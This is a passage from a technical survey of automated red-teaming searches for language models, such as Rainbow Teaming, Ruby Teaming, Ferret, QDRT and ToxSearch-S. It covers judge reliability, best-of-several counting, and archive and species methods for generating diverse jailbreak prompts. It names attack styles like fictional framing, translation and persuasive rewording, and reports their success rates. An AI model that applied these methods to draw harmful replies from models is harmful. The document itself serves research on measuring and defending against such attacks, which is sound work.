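Requiring a second verdict helps, but the benefit depends on how often the two verdicts are wrong about the same replies. The table continues the example of 20 failed attempts.

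| Rule for accepting a prompt | Failures wrongly passed | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 5% | 64% |
| Majority of three, with independent errors | 0.7% | 14% |
| Two passes, with independent errors | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two passes, second verdict repeats half the errors | 2.5% | 40% |
| Two passes, second verdict repeats 80% of the errors | 4% | 56% |

The program only needs to run the second judge on prompts that pass the first, and here only one in 20 failures does. Requiring both judges to pass a prompt also rejects some real successes. If each judge independently recognizes 90% of them, only 81% pass both.

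Running the same judge again on the same reply removes only the randomness in its verdicts. A judge that always gives the same verdict would repeat every error, and the figure would stay at 64%. Using a different judge is better, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges tend to get the same replies wrong. Three of its four judges were right on slightly more than half of all replies, but on only 17% to 30% of those that every other judge got wrong. These three therefore repeated 70% to 83% of the errors the other judges shared, which is closest to the last row of the table. The comparison is rough because the errors include harmful replies that the judges missed as well as harmless ones that they marked as harmful.

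The program can also test whether a prompt works reliably by sending it to the target again. Researchers who use quality-diversity search in robotics have studied this problem for longer. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes how MAP-Elites fills its grid with "lucky" solutions, which keep their place over better ones because they did unusually well in their only evaluation. One remedy is to retest a stored solution whenever a new one competes for its place, and to require as many evaluations of the new solution as the stored one has had.

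For their final results, Flageat and Cully discard the scores from the search, evaluate each stored solution 512 more times, and build a corrected archive from the median results. This is practical in a fast simulator, but for 100 prompts it would take 51,200 replies from a language model. Ten replies per prompt would take only 1,000 in total and would expose most of the prompts that scored well by luck.

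Recent prompt searches differ in how thoroughly they check their scoring. *AgenticRed* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that designs whole red-teaming systems. The researchers tested these systems on requests not used in the search, with both the original judge and a second one, and success still rose over the generations. *EvoFlint* (2026), an archive search over multi-turn attacks, uses a single GPT-4o judge and reports no test of how the choice of judge affects its results.

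### Random replies and best-of-several counting

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If a target model answers a trivia question wrongly 10% of the time, testing the question only once will give an error rate of either 0% or 100%.

Many studies send each request several times and count it as a success if any reply passes. If each reply succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K replies is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this chance is 60% with 90 replies and 98% with 392.

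In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison that mixed the two ways of counting. The reported success rates were 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The 89% came from selecting the best of 392 replies to each request and the 31% from a single reply, so the comparison could not show which method was more effective.

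Repeating a request many times can work about as well as elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2-chat 7B 50 times, with the randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88%, with a somewhat different judge. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, which made success easier. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 plainly harmful requests and ordinary settings. Sending each request to Llama 2 7B once produced no successes. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 50% according to the Qwen3 judge and about 42% according to a person's informal reading. Keyword matching gave 100%, but it accepted some incoherent replies.

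Counting only the best of several tries is reasonable when a real attacker could also keep trying, as long as every method gets the same number. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of tries allowed could reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially scored 64%, and one that frames it as fiction scored 32%. When each could produce at most five replies, the scores were 16% and 66%. The rewriting attack also ran one search instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that researchers report how far an attack's best result lies from its average over many settings.

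More replies, like more attempts per cell, also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate against Gemma 3 1B, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of its claimed successes that people confirmed). The researchers recommend collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

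### Why success rates from different judges cannot be compared

The results of Nguyen and colleagues show that one judge is not always stricter than another, so researchers cannot simply convert between the judges' success rates. The table gives average success rates over three target models for three of the study's eight attacks.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
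| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Keyword matching and the classifier ranked translation first of the eight attacks, while the Qwen3 judge ranked it last. The classifier counted fewer fictional-framing replies as successes than the Qwen3 judge did, and far more translation replies. Nobody had labelled these replies by hand, so the disagreement doesn't show which judge was right. The judges also use different definitions of success, and avoiding a refusal is a much easier standard to meet than giving a useful answer.

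A single judge can make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured success rate as R = tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rate is 46% for the first model (t = 0.76, f = 0.16) and 60% for the second (t = 0.90, f = 0.30), because the judge's mistakes on the second model are mostly false successes.

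Researchers who know t and f can correct the reported rate with α = (R − f)/(t − f), which gives 50% for both models. This formula works for rates based on one reply per request. To estimate t and f, people have to label a separate sample of replies for each target and attack, including some replies that the judge rejected.

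## How a MAP-Elites archive keeps diverse prompts

A search can converge even with a perfect judge, because an accurate ranking still removes mediocre candidates that could have led to new kinds of prompts. Shelar and Desell describe the same risk in security testing, where a search that uses a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one family of attacks.

MAP-Elites gives each kind of candidate its own cell in a grid, and a new candidate competes only with the one already stored in its cell. Mouret and Clune explain the benefit with a comparison they credit to Lehman and Stanley. Scoring all candidates against one another is like trying to find the fastest butterfly by racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers.

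### The algorithm and its measures

The user supplies two functions. The fitness function f(x) scores a candidate x. The descriptor function d(x) returns the features that determine its cell, such as "chemistry, short". For a numerical feature such as length, the user first chooses the ranges that count as short, medium and long. The simplest version of the algorithm then runs as follows:

```
archive ← empty grid
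repeat until the evaluation budget runs out:
    if any starting candidates remain:
        x ← next starting candidate
    else:
        parent ← elite of a randomly chosen filled cell
        x ← mutate(parent)
    cell ← d(x)
    score ← f(x)
    if archive[cell] is empty or score > archive[cell].score:
        archive[cell] ← (x, score)
return archive
```

The last "if" is the replacement rule, and the candidate that currently holds a cell is its elite. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, summarize an archive with two numbers:

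- Coverage = filled cells / all cells
- QD-score = Σ f(x), summed over all elites x

Mouret and Clune define coverage slightly differently, leaving out cells that no candidate could fill.

Suppose a trivia search sorts questions by three topics and three lengths. The program asks the target each question ten times, and the share of wrong answers is the question's fitness. After a while, the archive holds six elites:

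| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chemistry | empty | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Sport | empty | empty | 0.6 |

Next, the mutator writes a short chemistry question that the target gets wrong three times out of ten. Its cell is empty, so the program stores it. Coverage rises from 6/9 to 7/9 and the QD-score from 3.9 to 4.2. An ordinary population that holds only the six best questions would drop this one, because it scores 0.3 and the worst of the six scores 0.4.

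The two methods can also treat a strong candidate differently. If the mutator now writes a medium-length geography question with a fitness of 0.85, the population of six adds it and drops the question with a fitness of 0.4, its only medium-length one about chemistry. The archive program rejects the new question because the cell for medium-length geography questions already holds one with a fitness of 0.9.

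Adding the short chemistry question lowered the average fitness of the stored questions from 0.65 to 0.60, even though the archive lost nothing. The average is therefore a poor measure of progress. The QD-score avoids this problem, but it is 4.5 for both nine elites at 0.5 and five at 0.9. Reporting coverage as well distinguishes the two cases.

According to Mouret and Clune, a cell can stay empty either because no candidate with the cell's features exists or because the search failed to find one. Similarly, if a cell's best prompt is weak, the model may be robust to that kind of prompt, or the search may have failed to find a stronger one.

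### Stepping stones

The short chemistry question with a fitness of 0.3 is of little use to a tester by itself, but rewriting it might produce a harder question, or a short question about sport that fills another empty cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues stored failures for this purpose in their trivia search. A question scored 1 if the judge considered it factual and found the larger model's answer better than the target's. A question that failed this test could still enter an empty cell, with a score of 0.1. The search's mean fitness was 0.91, so about 90% of the stored questions must have passed. For questions written from scratch, the mean was 0.79, so just over three quarters must have passed.

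Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in an archive of small neural networks, sorted by modularity and by how much wiring they used. Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, though many of the best had one from a moderate distance away. The full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites passed through many regions. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell.

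Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, suggest why this works. Elites from different cells tend to share much of their underlying design, even when they behave differently. Something similar may be true of prompts. The question about where Australia's parliament used to sit relies on an obvious wrong answer, and so does a question on another topic, "Which city hosted the Summer Olympics immediately before London in 2012?"

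### How Rainbow Teaming adapts the algorithm

The original algorithm mutates a parent without aiming for a particular cell, then checks which cell the result belongs in. This is largely unavoidable in robotics, because nobody can write down a good robot directly from its desired height and energy use. Mouret and Clune note that if a search could move directly from one cell to another, an exhaustive search of the grid would make MAP-Elites unnecessary.

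A language model comes close to making that possible, because it can write a short chemistry question on request. It still can't guarantee that the question will be hard. Rainbow Teaming, the method of Samvelyan and colleagues, therefore keeps the archive but chooses the destination first:

1. The program picks a parent at random from the archive.
2. It picks a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
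3. The mutator rewrites the parent once for each feature, for example first to change the topic and then to change the length.
4. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. The target replies, and a judge compares the reply with the one that the target cell's stored prompt produced. The winning prompt takes the cell.

Choosing the cell in advance counters the mutator's bias and lets the program avoid cells that already hold strong prompts. It also removes the need for a classifier to sort each new prompt, which Samvelyan and colleagues list as an advantage because classifiers make mistakes. However, the program files each prompt under the requested category even if the prompt doesn't fit it.

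Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025), in *FERRET*, give a formula for favouring weak cells. If cell i has fitness F_i, the program picks it with probability

P(i) = e^((1 − F_i)/T) / Σ_j e^((1 − F_j)/T)

The temperature T controls how strong the preference is. Samvelyan and colleagues used T = 0.1. At that setting, the formula makes a cell with fitness 0.4 about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one with fitness 0.9. At T = 1, it would be only 1.6 times as likely.

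A strong preference can waste evaluations. In the trivia grid with seven elites, if the program assigns empty cells a fitness of 0, the two empty cells together receive 96% of the attempts. This is sensible if the mutator can fill them, but if one is impossible to fill, the search will keep using many of its evaluations on that cell.

### Results and ablations

For their main safety experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues used a 10 × 10 grid. Its two features were the category of harm that the target's reply might involve and the style of the request, such as slang or role play. The mutator wrote the first prompts from the category names, so the experiments did not need an existing collection.

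Each run lasted 2,000 iterations with at least 16 prompts per iteration, so it tried at least 32,000 rewrites, or at least 320 per cell on average. GPT-4 judged about 92% of the final prompts successful against both Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate was also 90% or higher against the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

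Many of the prompts also worked on models they had not evolved against. Developers can use these prompts as training data. Meta used the method to find adversarial prompts for Llama 3, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA.

Two ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see what it contributes, tested the value of stepping stones against Llama 2-chat 7B. In the first, the mutator ignored the archive and wrote each new prompt from scratch for a category of harm, then changed its style. In the second, it rewrote stored prompts but kept each rewrite in its parent's cell, which amounts to running 100 separate searches. Both versions had lower success rates than the full method. Samvelyan and colleagues plotted these results without tabulating them, so the trivia experiment gives the clearest numbers for writing from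 scratch. The second ablation shows that moving prompts between categories helps beyond the gain from improving old prompts.

The success rate also depends on how broad the cells are. In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the ten categories of harm with 100 specific behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and produced ten prompts for each. They generated four replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any reply passed. According to Llama Guard, 66 of the 1,000 prompts succeeded, covering 41 behaviours. According to JailbreakBench's own classifier, 8 succeeded, covering 7 behaviours. A broad category lets the search settle on whatever the target will most easily answer, which a specific request does not allow. The method still did better than a competing one with the same mutator, which had 14 successes according to Llama Guard and 1 according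 to the other classifier, from about 2,000 prompts.

### Keeping more than one prompt per cell

When a better prompt replaces the one in a cell, MAP-Elites discards the old prompt and any evidence of what had worked there. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) adds a memory to each cell. The memory holds the last three prompts that won the cell, each with a language model's short critique of how well it worked. The program gives the mutator this history when it next targets that cell.

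The experiment used 11 categories of harm and 10 styles, and Mistral 7B acted as mutator, judge and critic. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, Ruby Teaming reached a success rate of 74%, compared with 54% for Rainbow Teaming. Its successes were also spread more evenly across the categories. More than half of the gain came from two categories, privacy and specialized advice, and five categories did not change.

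Remembering more prompts did not always help. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four. The drop at four has no obvious cause and may be partly due to chance. Toh and colleagues also could not precisely reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, which they attribute mainly to their mutator being a tenth the size of the original.

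RainbowPlus, the search by Dang and colleagues, stores a population of prompts in each cell. Each iteration produces 20 rewrites for one cell, and the program adds every sufficiently distinct one whose fitness exceeds 0.6. It never replaces a prompt, so the archive only grows. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, the archive held an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

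Dang and colleagues report that diversity was about the same for both methods, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 means that the prompts share no words. Comparing all 10,418 prompts with one another takes a great deal of computation, so the researchers measured only the best prompt from each cell. The full archive may contain many close variants, so it may be less varied than the set of 100.

The fixed threshold would also reject the short chemistry question in the trivia example, which has a fitness of 0.3, and leave its cell empty. RainbowPlus therefore loses some weak prompts that could have led to stronger ones, in exchange for more variety among strong parents. This may be a bad trade when the target is hard to break and few prompts reach 0.6. In a test on 400 specified harmful requests, RainbowPlus succeeded on 79% with Llama 2 7B but only 6% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano, where a competing method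 reached 20.5%. Dang and colleagues suggest that the low GPT-4.1 Nano result came instead from the lack of a warm-up phase in which the search could refine its strategy first.

### When a prompt is in the wrong cell

The diversity of Rainbow Teaming's archive depends on accurate labels. If the mutator returns another geography question when the target is chemistry, and that question is stored under chemistry, the grid appears to cover more topics than it does.

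Pala and colleagues measured how often this happens with a small mutator, Mistral 7B. They scored the same archives with Llama Guard 2, which counted a success only if the target's reply was harmful in the prompt's assigned category, and with GPT-4, which counted any unsafe reply. Without a check on categories, Rainbow Teaming scored 49% with Llama Guard 2 and 92% with GPT-4. Many of its prompts evidently drew unsafe replies, but not in the category under which the program had stored them.

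Their own method, Ferret, makes two changes. It discards rewrites that a classifier places in the wrong harm category. It also produces several rewrites at each step, ranks those that pass this check, and lets only the best compete for the cell. The table shows results against Llama 2-chat 7B, including those for Rainbow Teaming with only the category check added.

| Search | Harmful in the assigned category (Llama Guard 2) | Unsafe in any way (GPT-4) |
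|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category check | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, ranking by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, ranking by Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% |
| Ferret, ranking by a trained reward model | 95% | 95% |

The category check accounts for most of the improvement on the strict measure. However, it used Llama Guard 2, the same classifier that produced the strict scores, so the search was partly selecting for prompts whose replies that classifier would label harmful. One sign of this is that the strict score is higher than the loose score in three of the table's five rows. A reply that is harmful in a particular category is also unsafe in general, so this could not happen if the two judges agreed.

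The reward model, which Pala and colleagues trained on 24,000 ranked pairs of prompts, avoided this gap. It also saved time, mostly early in the search. Ferret reached 75% on the strict measure in 112 minutes and 90% in 299 minutes, while Rainbow Teaming with the category check took 202 and 352 minutes.

Wrong labels seem less of a problem with a better mutator. Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama 2 70B and gave it worked examples for each style. Their archives for Llama 2-chat 7B scored 95% with Llama Guard, which also required a match to the assigned category, and 92% with GPT-4. Current models follow such instructions even better, so the 43-point gap probably overstates the problem for a search run today. However, these checks covered only the category of harm, not whether a prompt had the requested style.

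### Using the archive to measure other methods

The grid can also be used to measure prompts from any source. Wang and colleagues use it this way in QDRT, which trains language models to write attacks instead of evolving the attacks one by one. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles. Four copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each specialize in some of the styles.

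During training, the program requests a prompt for category c and style s. The reward for prompt x is

r(c, s, x) = average of [p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y)]

over the target's replies y. The three factors are the probabilities that the reply falls into category c, that the prompt has style s, and that the reply is unsafe. A prompt that works but belongs in another cell therefore earns little. The program also saves good prompts in a grid with several places per cell and trains on them again. In an ablation, adding this grid to ordinary training raised both coverage and QD-score, and rewarding the requested category and style raised them further.

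After training, Wang and colleagues put the generated prompts into an archive that holds one prompt per cell. A classifier assigned each prompt's harm category, and GPT-4.1 assigned its style. The table gives the averages against Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Mean fitness of filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
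| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 45.5 | 0.51 |
| Training for success only | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| Training for success and varied text | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| QDRT | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

QDRT leads the other two training methods only because it fills more cells; its elites are no stronger than theirs. Rainbow Teaming's coverage is strikingly low for a method that aims a prompt at every cell. Mislabelled prompts are a likely reason, since several prompts can land in the same cell when other models assign the labels, and only the best of them counts. The comparison may also favour trained models, which can keep producing prompts with little compute until they fill more cells.

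The scores depend on which model assigns the style labels. Wang and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, relabel the prompts from the three training methods, without changing the prompts or their harmfulness scores. Across three targets, every QD-score fell by 2% to 14%, although QDRT still ranked first each time. They add that a different list of styles could also change the absolute scores. QD-scores from different grids are not comparable, because fitness never exceeds 1 in either grid and the highest possible QD-score is therefore 9 in the trivia grid and 154 in this one.

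### Overlapping cells

An archive can hold near-duplicate prompts even when every label is correct, because a prompt can fit several cells. "What gas makes bread dough rise?" is a question about both chemistry and cooking. If it is hard for the target, a search can store almost the same question under both topics, and both copies will count toward coverage.

Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter is meant to prevent this. It measures how many words and short phrases a rewrite shares with its parent, and rejected about 24% of rewrites. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search with and without the filter. Self-BLEU in the table measures how much each prompt's wording overlaps with the rest of the archive, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. The compression ratio is how many times smaller the archive gets when compressed, and is higher for repetitive text.

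| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (GPT-4) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the search achieved a nearly perfect success rate by reusing highly effective prompts in many cells. A developer can learn from such an archive that one weakness spans categories, but not much about other weaknesses. The filter makes the wording much more varied, which seems worth the seven-point drop in success rate.

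The filter compares a rewrite only with its parent, so two rewrites of the same parent can both pass even if they resemble each other, and they may end up in different cells. Shared wording is also an incomplete test, since two questions can contain the same trap in different words. A stricter program would compare each new prompt with the whole archive by meaning, but this would take more computation and might reject prompts that could later lead to better ones.

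### The cost of adding features

If a grid mixes together prompts that a tester wants to keep apart, the tester can add another feature, but each feature multiplies the number of cells. Three topics and three lengths make 9 cells, adding three question words makes 27, and adding ten languages makes 270. With a budget of 2,000 evaluations, the average number of attempts per cell falls from about 222 to 74 and then to 7. The features that Samvelyan and colleagues list for trivia (ten topics, four question words and ten length ranges) allow 400 combinations.

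This growth is a particular problem for prompt searches because MAP-Elites already needs many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret point out, and evaluating each prompt requires replies from large models. Mouret and Clune describe a version that starts with a few large cells and divides them as the search proceeds. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, instead fix the number of regions in advance. They spread that many centre points evenly through the feature space and assign each candidate to the nearest one. Adding a feature then makes the regions broader instead of more numerous. The method needs a meaningful distance between candidates. Length provides one, but topics and styles need a further measure, such as an embedding.

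### Categories chosen in advance

A grid of topics and lengths has no cell for negation. If a model failed on nearly every question phrased in the negative, any failures the search found would be scattered across all nine cells, and a developer could look at a full archive without noticing the pattern. Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both acknowledge that people have to define the features by hand, and suggest that later systems could discover them automatically.

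Researchers also tend to reuse one another's categories. Ruby Teaming and Ferret take their ten styles from Rainbow Teaming, and QDRT uses the same ten plus undisguised requests. T-MAP also sorts prompts by risk and style, even though it targets agents. Shared categories make results easier to compare, but a kind of attack missing from the shared list could go undetected in several studies.

Filling every cell of the archive therefore does not mean that the search has covered every possible attack. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) makes this point about models that grade the individual steps of a written solution. Its search altered solutions in five ways, such as padding them with plausible but empty checks, at five levels of intensity, and kept the alteration that most inflated the grade in each of the 25 cells. A worst-case guarantee would need a way to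 measure the distance between any two attacks, and a covering radius, which is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest one tested. There is no agreed way to measure such a distance for prompts in general.

Shelar and Desell group prompts into species by how similar their texts are, instead of using fixed categories. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* compares a search of this type with RainbowPlus.

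## Grouping prompts into species and measuring their diversity

Because species form during the search, an unexpected kind of prompt can start a new one. In the trivia search, questions phrased in the negative could become a species even though the grid had no cell for them. This depends on how the program measures similarity. If it mostly compares topics, it will group a negative question about rivers with the other questions about rivers.

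Species affect the search mainly through the choice of parents. In Shelar and Desell's searches, the program usually picks a species at random and takes two parents from it, so a mediocre species gets as many chances to reproduce as the best one. When the top score stops improving, the program takes one parent from each of three species. When average fitness stops rising, it concentrates on the best species. It stops taking parents from any species that has gone seven generations without improving.

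The designer still has to choose a measure of distance between prompts and a rule that turns distances into groups.

### Measuring the distance between two prompts

ToxSearch is Shelar and Desell's evolutionary search for prompts that draw toxic replies from a model, and ToxSearch-S adds species to it. According to *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ToxSearch-S computes the distance between prompts u and v as

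d(u, v) = 0.7 · (1 − cos(e_u, e_v))/2 + 0.3 · ‖s_u − s_v‖/√8

Here e is the embedding of a prompt, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The response profile s contains eight scores that Google's moderation service, Perspective API, gives the target's reply. Each half of the formula ranges from 0 to 1 before weighting. The second half is meant to separate prompts that read alike but get different replies.

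At the start of the search, the replies contribute only about 2% of a typical distance between prompts. Among the 100 starting prompts, the median distance was 0.434 for the texts and 0.022 for the response profiles, or about 0.304 and 0.007 after weighting. The replies' share may grow later, once some are toxic and others are not.

Giving more weight to the replies had a larger effect by shrinking all the distances relative to a fixed cutoff of 0.25, which was much the same as loosening the cutoff. With text alone, 0.6% of pairs fell below the cutoff and no species formed. With weights of 0.7 for text and 0.3 for replies, 7.9% fell below it and seven species formed. With equal weights, 80% fell below it.

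### Leaders, neighbours and chains

Leader-follower grouping builds each species around its fittest member, the leader. In the version that Shelar and Desell tested in November 2026, the program takes new prompts in order of fitness and handles each one as follows:

1. It finds the nearest prompt among the leaders and a pool of unassigned prompts.
2. If even that prompt is beyond the cutoff distance, the new prompt goes into the pool.
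3. If the nearest prompt is a leader, the new prompt joins that species, and takes over as leader if it is fitter.
4. If the nearest prompt is in the pool, the two start a new species.

Species merge when their leaders come close together. When a species exceeds 25 members, the program removes the least fit from breeding.

Density-based grouping forms species from prompts that lie close together, without using leaders. DBSCAN, the standard algorithm of this kind, treats a prompt as a core if at least a chosen number of prompts, including itself, lie within a fixed radius of it. Cores within that radius of each other belong to the same species, and any other prompt within the radius of a core joins that core's species. The remaining prompts stay unassigned. Shelar and Desell used an incremental version that updates the groups as new prompts arrive.

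The two rules can group the same prompts quite differently. Take four trivia questions:

- A: "What is the capital of Australia?"
- B: "What is the largest city in Australia?"
- C: "What is the largest gold mine in Australia?"
- D: "What is the chemical symbol for gold?"

Suppose the distances between them are as follows.

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| B | | 0.09 | 0.16 |
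| C | | | 0.09 |

With a radius of 0.10 and a minimum of two, every question is a core. A links to B, B to C and C to D, so DBSCAN puts all four into one species. The questions about the capital of Australia and the symbol for gold are grouped together although they are more than twice the radius apart. Raising the minimum to three doesn't break this chain, because B and C are still cores and A and D join as their neighbours.

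If leader-follower grouping uses the same cutoff and fitness falls from A to D, B joins A's species. C is close to B but 0.15 from the leader, A, so it goes into the pool. D is close enough to C to start a second species with it. One species is about Australian cities and the other about gold. However, if B were the fittest, A and C would both join it and D would be left alone, so the groups depend on which prompt leads.

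A chain affects the search because parents come from the same species. In the single large species, the mutator may have to combine a question about capitals with one about chemistry. The two topics also share one species' chance of being picked, whereas separate species would each have had their own chance.

### ToxSearch-S compared with RainbowPlus

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, a short paper from January 2026, reported the first results for species. It compared ToxSearch-S with plain ToxSearch over five runs each. The highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, but each figure is the maximum over all five runs, so one lucky run could account for much of the gap.

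A larger study in June, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, did not reliably find this advantage. It ran ToxSearch, ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus (which uses a fixed grid) seven times each, with about 1,000 evaluations per run. All three started from the same 100 prompts and used Llama 3.1 8B as both mutator and target. ToxSearch-S had the lowest median peak score and RainbowPlus the highest, but differences of this size could easily be chance with so few runs. ToxSearch-S was reliably slower than the other two at finding toxic prompts, as measured by summing the best score so far over the whole run.

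The researchers then measured the diversity of the 50 most toxic distinct prompts from each run in two ways. Spread, the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, was wider in every RainbowPlus run than in every ToxSearch-S run. But DBSCAN reliably found more clusters among the ToxSearch-S prompts than among the RainbowPlus prompts.

The paper interprets the clusters as distinct kinds of behaviour that species help preserve. However, a cluster needed at least three similar prompts, so 50 prompts that were all unlike one another would form no clusters. RainbowPlus may therefore have fewer clusters partly because its prompts are more scattered. ToxSearch-S also did not differ reliably from plain ToxSearch in spread or cluster count, so the June results do not show that species made the top prompts more diverse.

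The comparison may favour RainbowPlus because it rewrites whole sentences, while many ToxSearch-S mutations are small, such as replacing one word or adding typing errors. Small changes have little time to add up in 1,000 evaluations, and few species had stopped improving when the runs ended.

ToxSearch-S can also spread its work over several processes. A central program keeps the population and its species, while workers rewrite prompts and have the replies scored. Unlike islands, which evolve separately, these workers draw on one shared population. The median run took 12.8 hours without workers, 7.0 hours with two (1.83 times as fast) and 4.0 hours with four (3.22 times as fast). Adding workers did not reliably change peak toxicity.

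Runs with four workers ended with a median of 40 species, compared with 19 for runs without workers. Both used the same grouping rules and budget, but the workers' results reached the central program in a different order and in different batches. A species count can therefore double for reasons unrelated to how many weaknesses the search has found.

### How the similarity measure shapes the groups

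In their November study, Shelar and Desell tested combinations of distance measure and grouping rule. One measure was the distance between embeddings, without the response profile. For the other, a small model estimated how strongly each prompt entailed, or implied, the other, and the distance was 1 minus the average of the two estimates. Under this measure, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" should be very close.

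They first grouped 3,139 prompts saved from earlier searches, using a cutoff of 0.10. To find prompts in the wrong group, they traced each prompt back to its starting prompt, compared it with the starting prompts using a different embedding model, and reviewed 1,492 unclear cases by hand.

| Distance and grouping rule | Species | Unassigned prompts | Largest species, as share of assigned prompts | Off-topic members |
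|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embedding, density | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment, leader-follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment, density | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The last row shows the chain problem on a large scale. The entailment model sometimes placed prompts on different topics close together, and density grouping joined the topics through those links. Leader-follower grouping used the same distances but largely avoided this, because every member has to be close to the leader. At this cutoff, the entailment measure linked only about half as many pairs as the embedding measure did, so the problem was not simply a result of more links.

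Embeddings can also produce chains if the radius is slightly too large. With density grouping, the number of species fell from 167 at a radius of 0.10 to 20 at 0.20, where one species held 96% of the assigned prompts. At 0.30 there was only one species, even though only about 5% of all pairs were within that radius. Leader-follower grouping still produced 123 species at 0.30.

Shelar and Desell then ran each combination as a live search ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. An OpenAI moderation model scored each reply for illicit content. The table shows medians at the end of the runs, with fitness averaged over each run's 50 best prompts.

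| Search | Species | Largest species, as share of assigned prompts | Fitness of top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-follower | 89 | 4% | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density | 55 | 20.5% | 0.80 |
| Entailment, leader-follower | 60.5 | 7% | 0.63 |
| Entailment, density | 2 | 99.5% | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The groups again differed sharply, as expected from the saved prompts. Whether fitness differed is much less clear. The 95% interval for the advantage of density grouping over leader-follower grouping ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with entailment, so both are compatible with no advantage. Any advantage might also come from something other than the grouping, because the leader-follower version had barred roughly a fifth of its prompts from becoming parents by the end, and the density version has no such rule.

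Neither grouping rule consistently slowed the loss of variety among the top 50 prompts, and having more species did not make the top prompts more varied. The search with a median of two species reached the same fitness as the one with 55.

However, the two searches that reached 0.80 differed in how many topics their high-scoring prompts covered. Across the runs with embeddings and density grouping, 21 species contained a prompt that scored above 0.9, and they covered 20 topics. With entailment and density grouping, 70 unassigned prompts scored that high, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them belonged to the topic of a single starting prompt. This comparison somewhat favors the first search, because a species counts once however many variants it contains, while unassigned prompts are counted individually. The gap in topics is still large, and neither the fitness score nor the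 species count would have shown it.

### Comparing measures of diversity

Four measures are common in this research. Each leaves out something that a tester would want to know.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU | How little wording the prompts share | Paraphrases count as variety |
| Mean embedding distance | How far apart the prompts' embeddings are on average | Two tight groups far apart can score as well as an even spread |
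| Cluster count | How many groups of similar prompts there are | Unusual prompts with no neighbours count for nothing |
| Coverage | How many predefined categories are filled | Differences within a category, and kinds of prompt that nobody listed |

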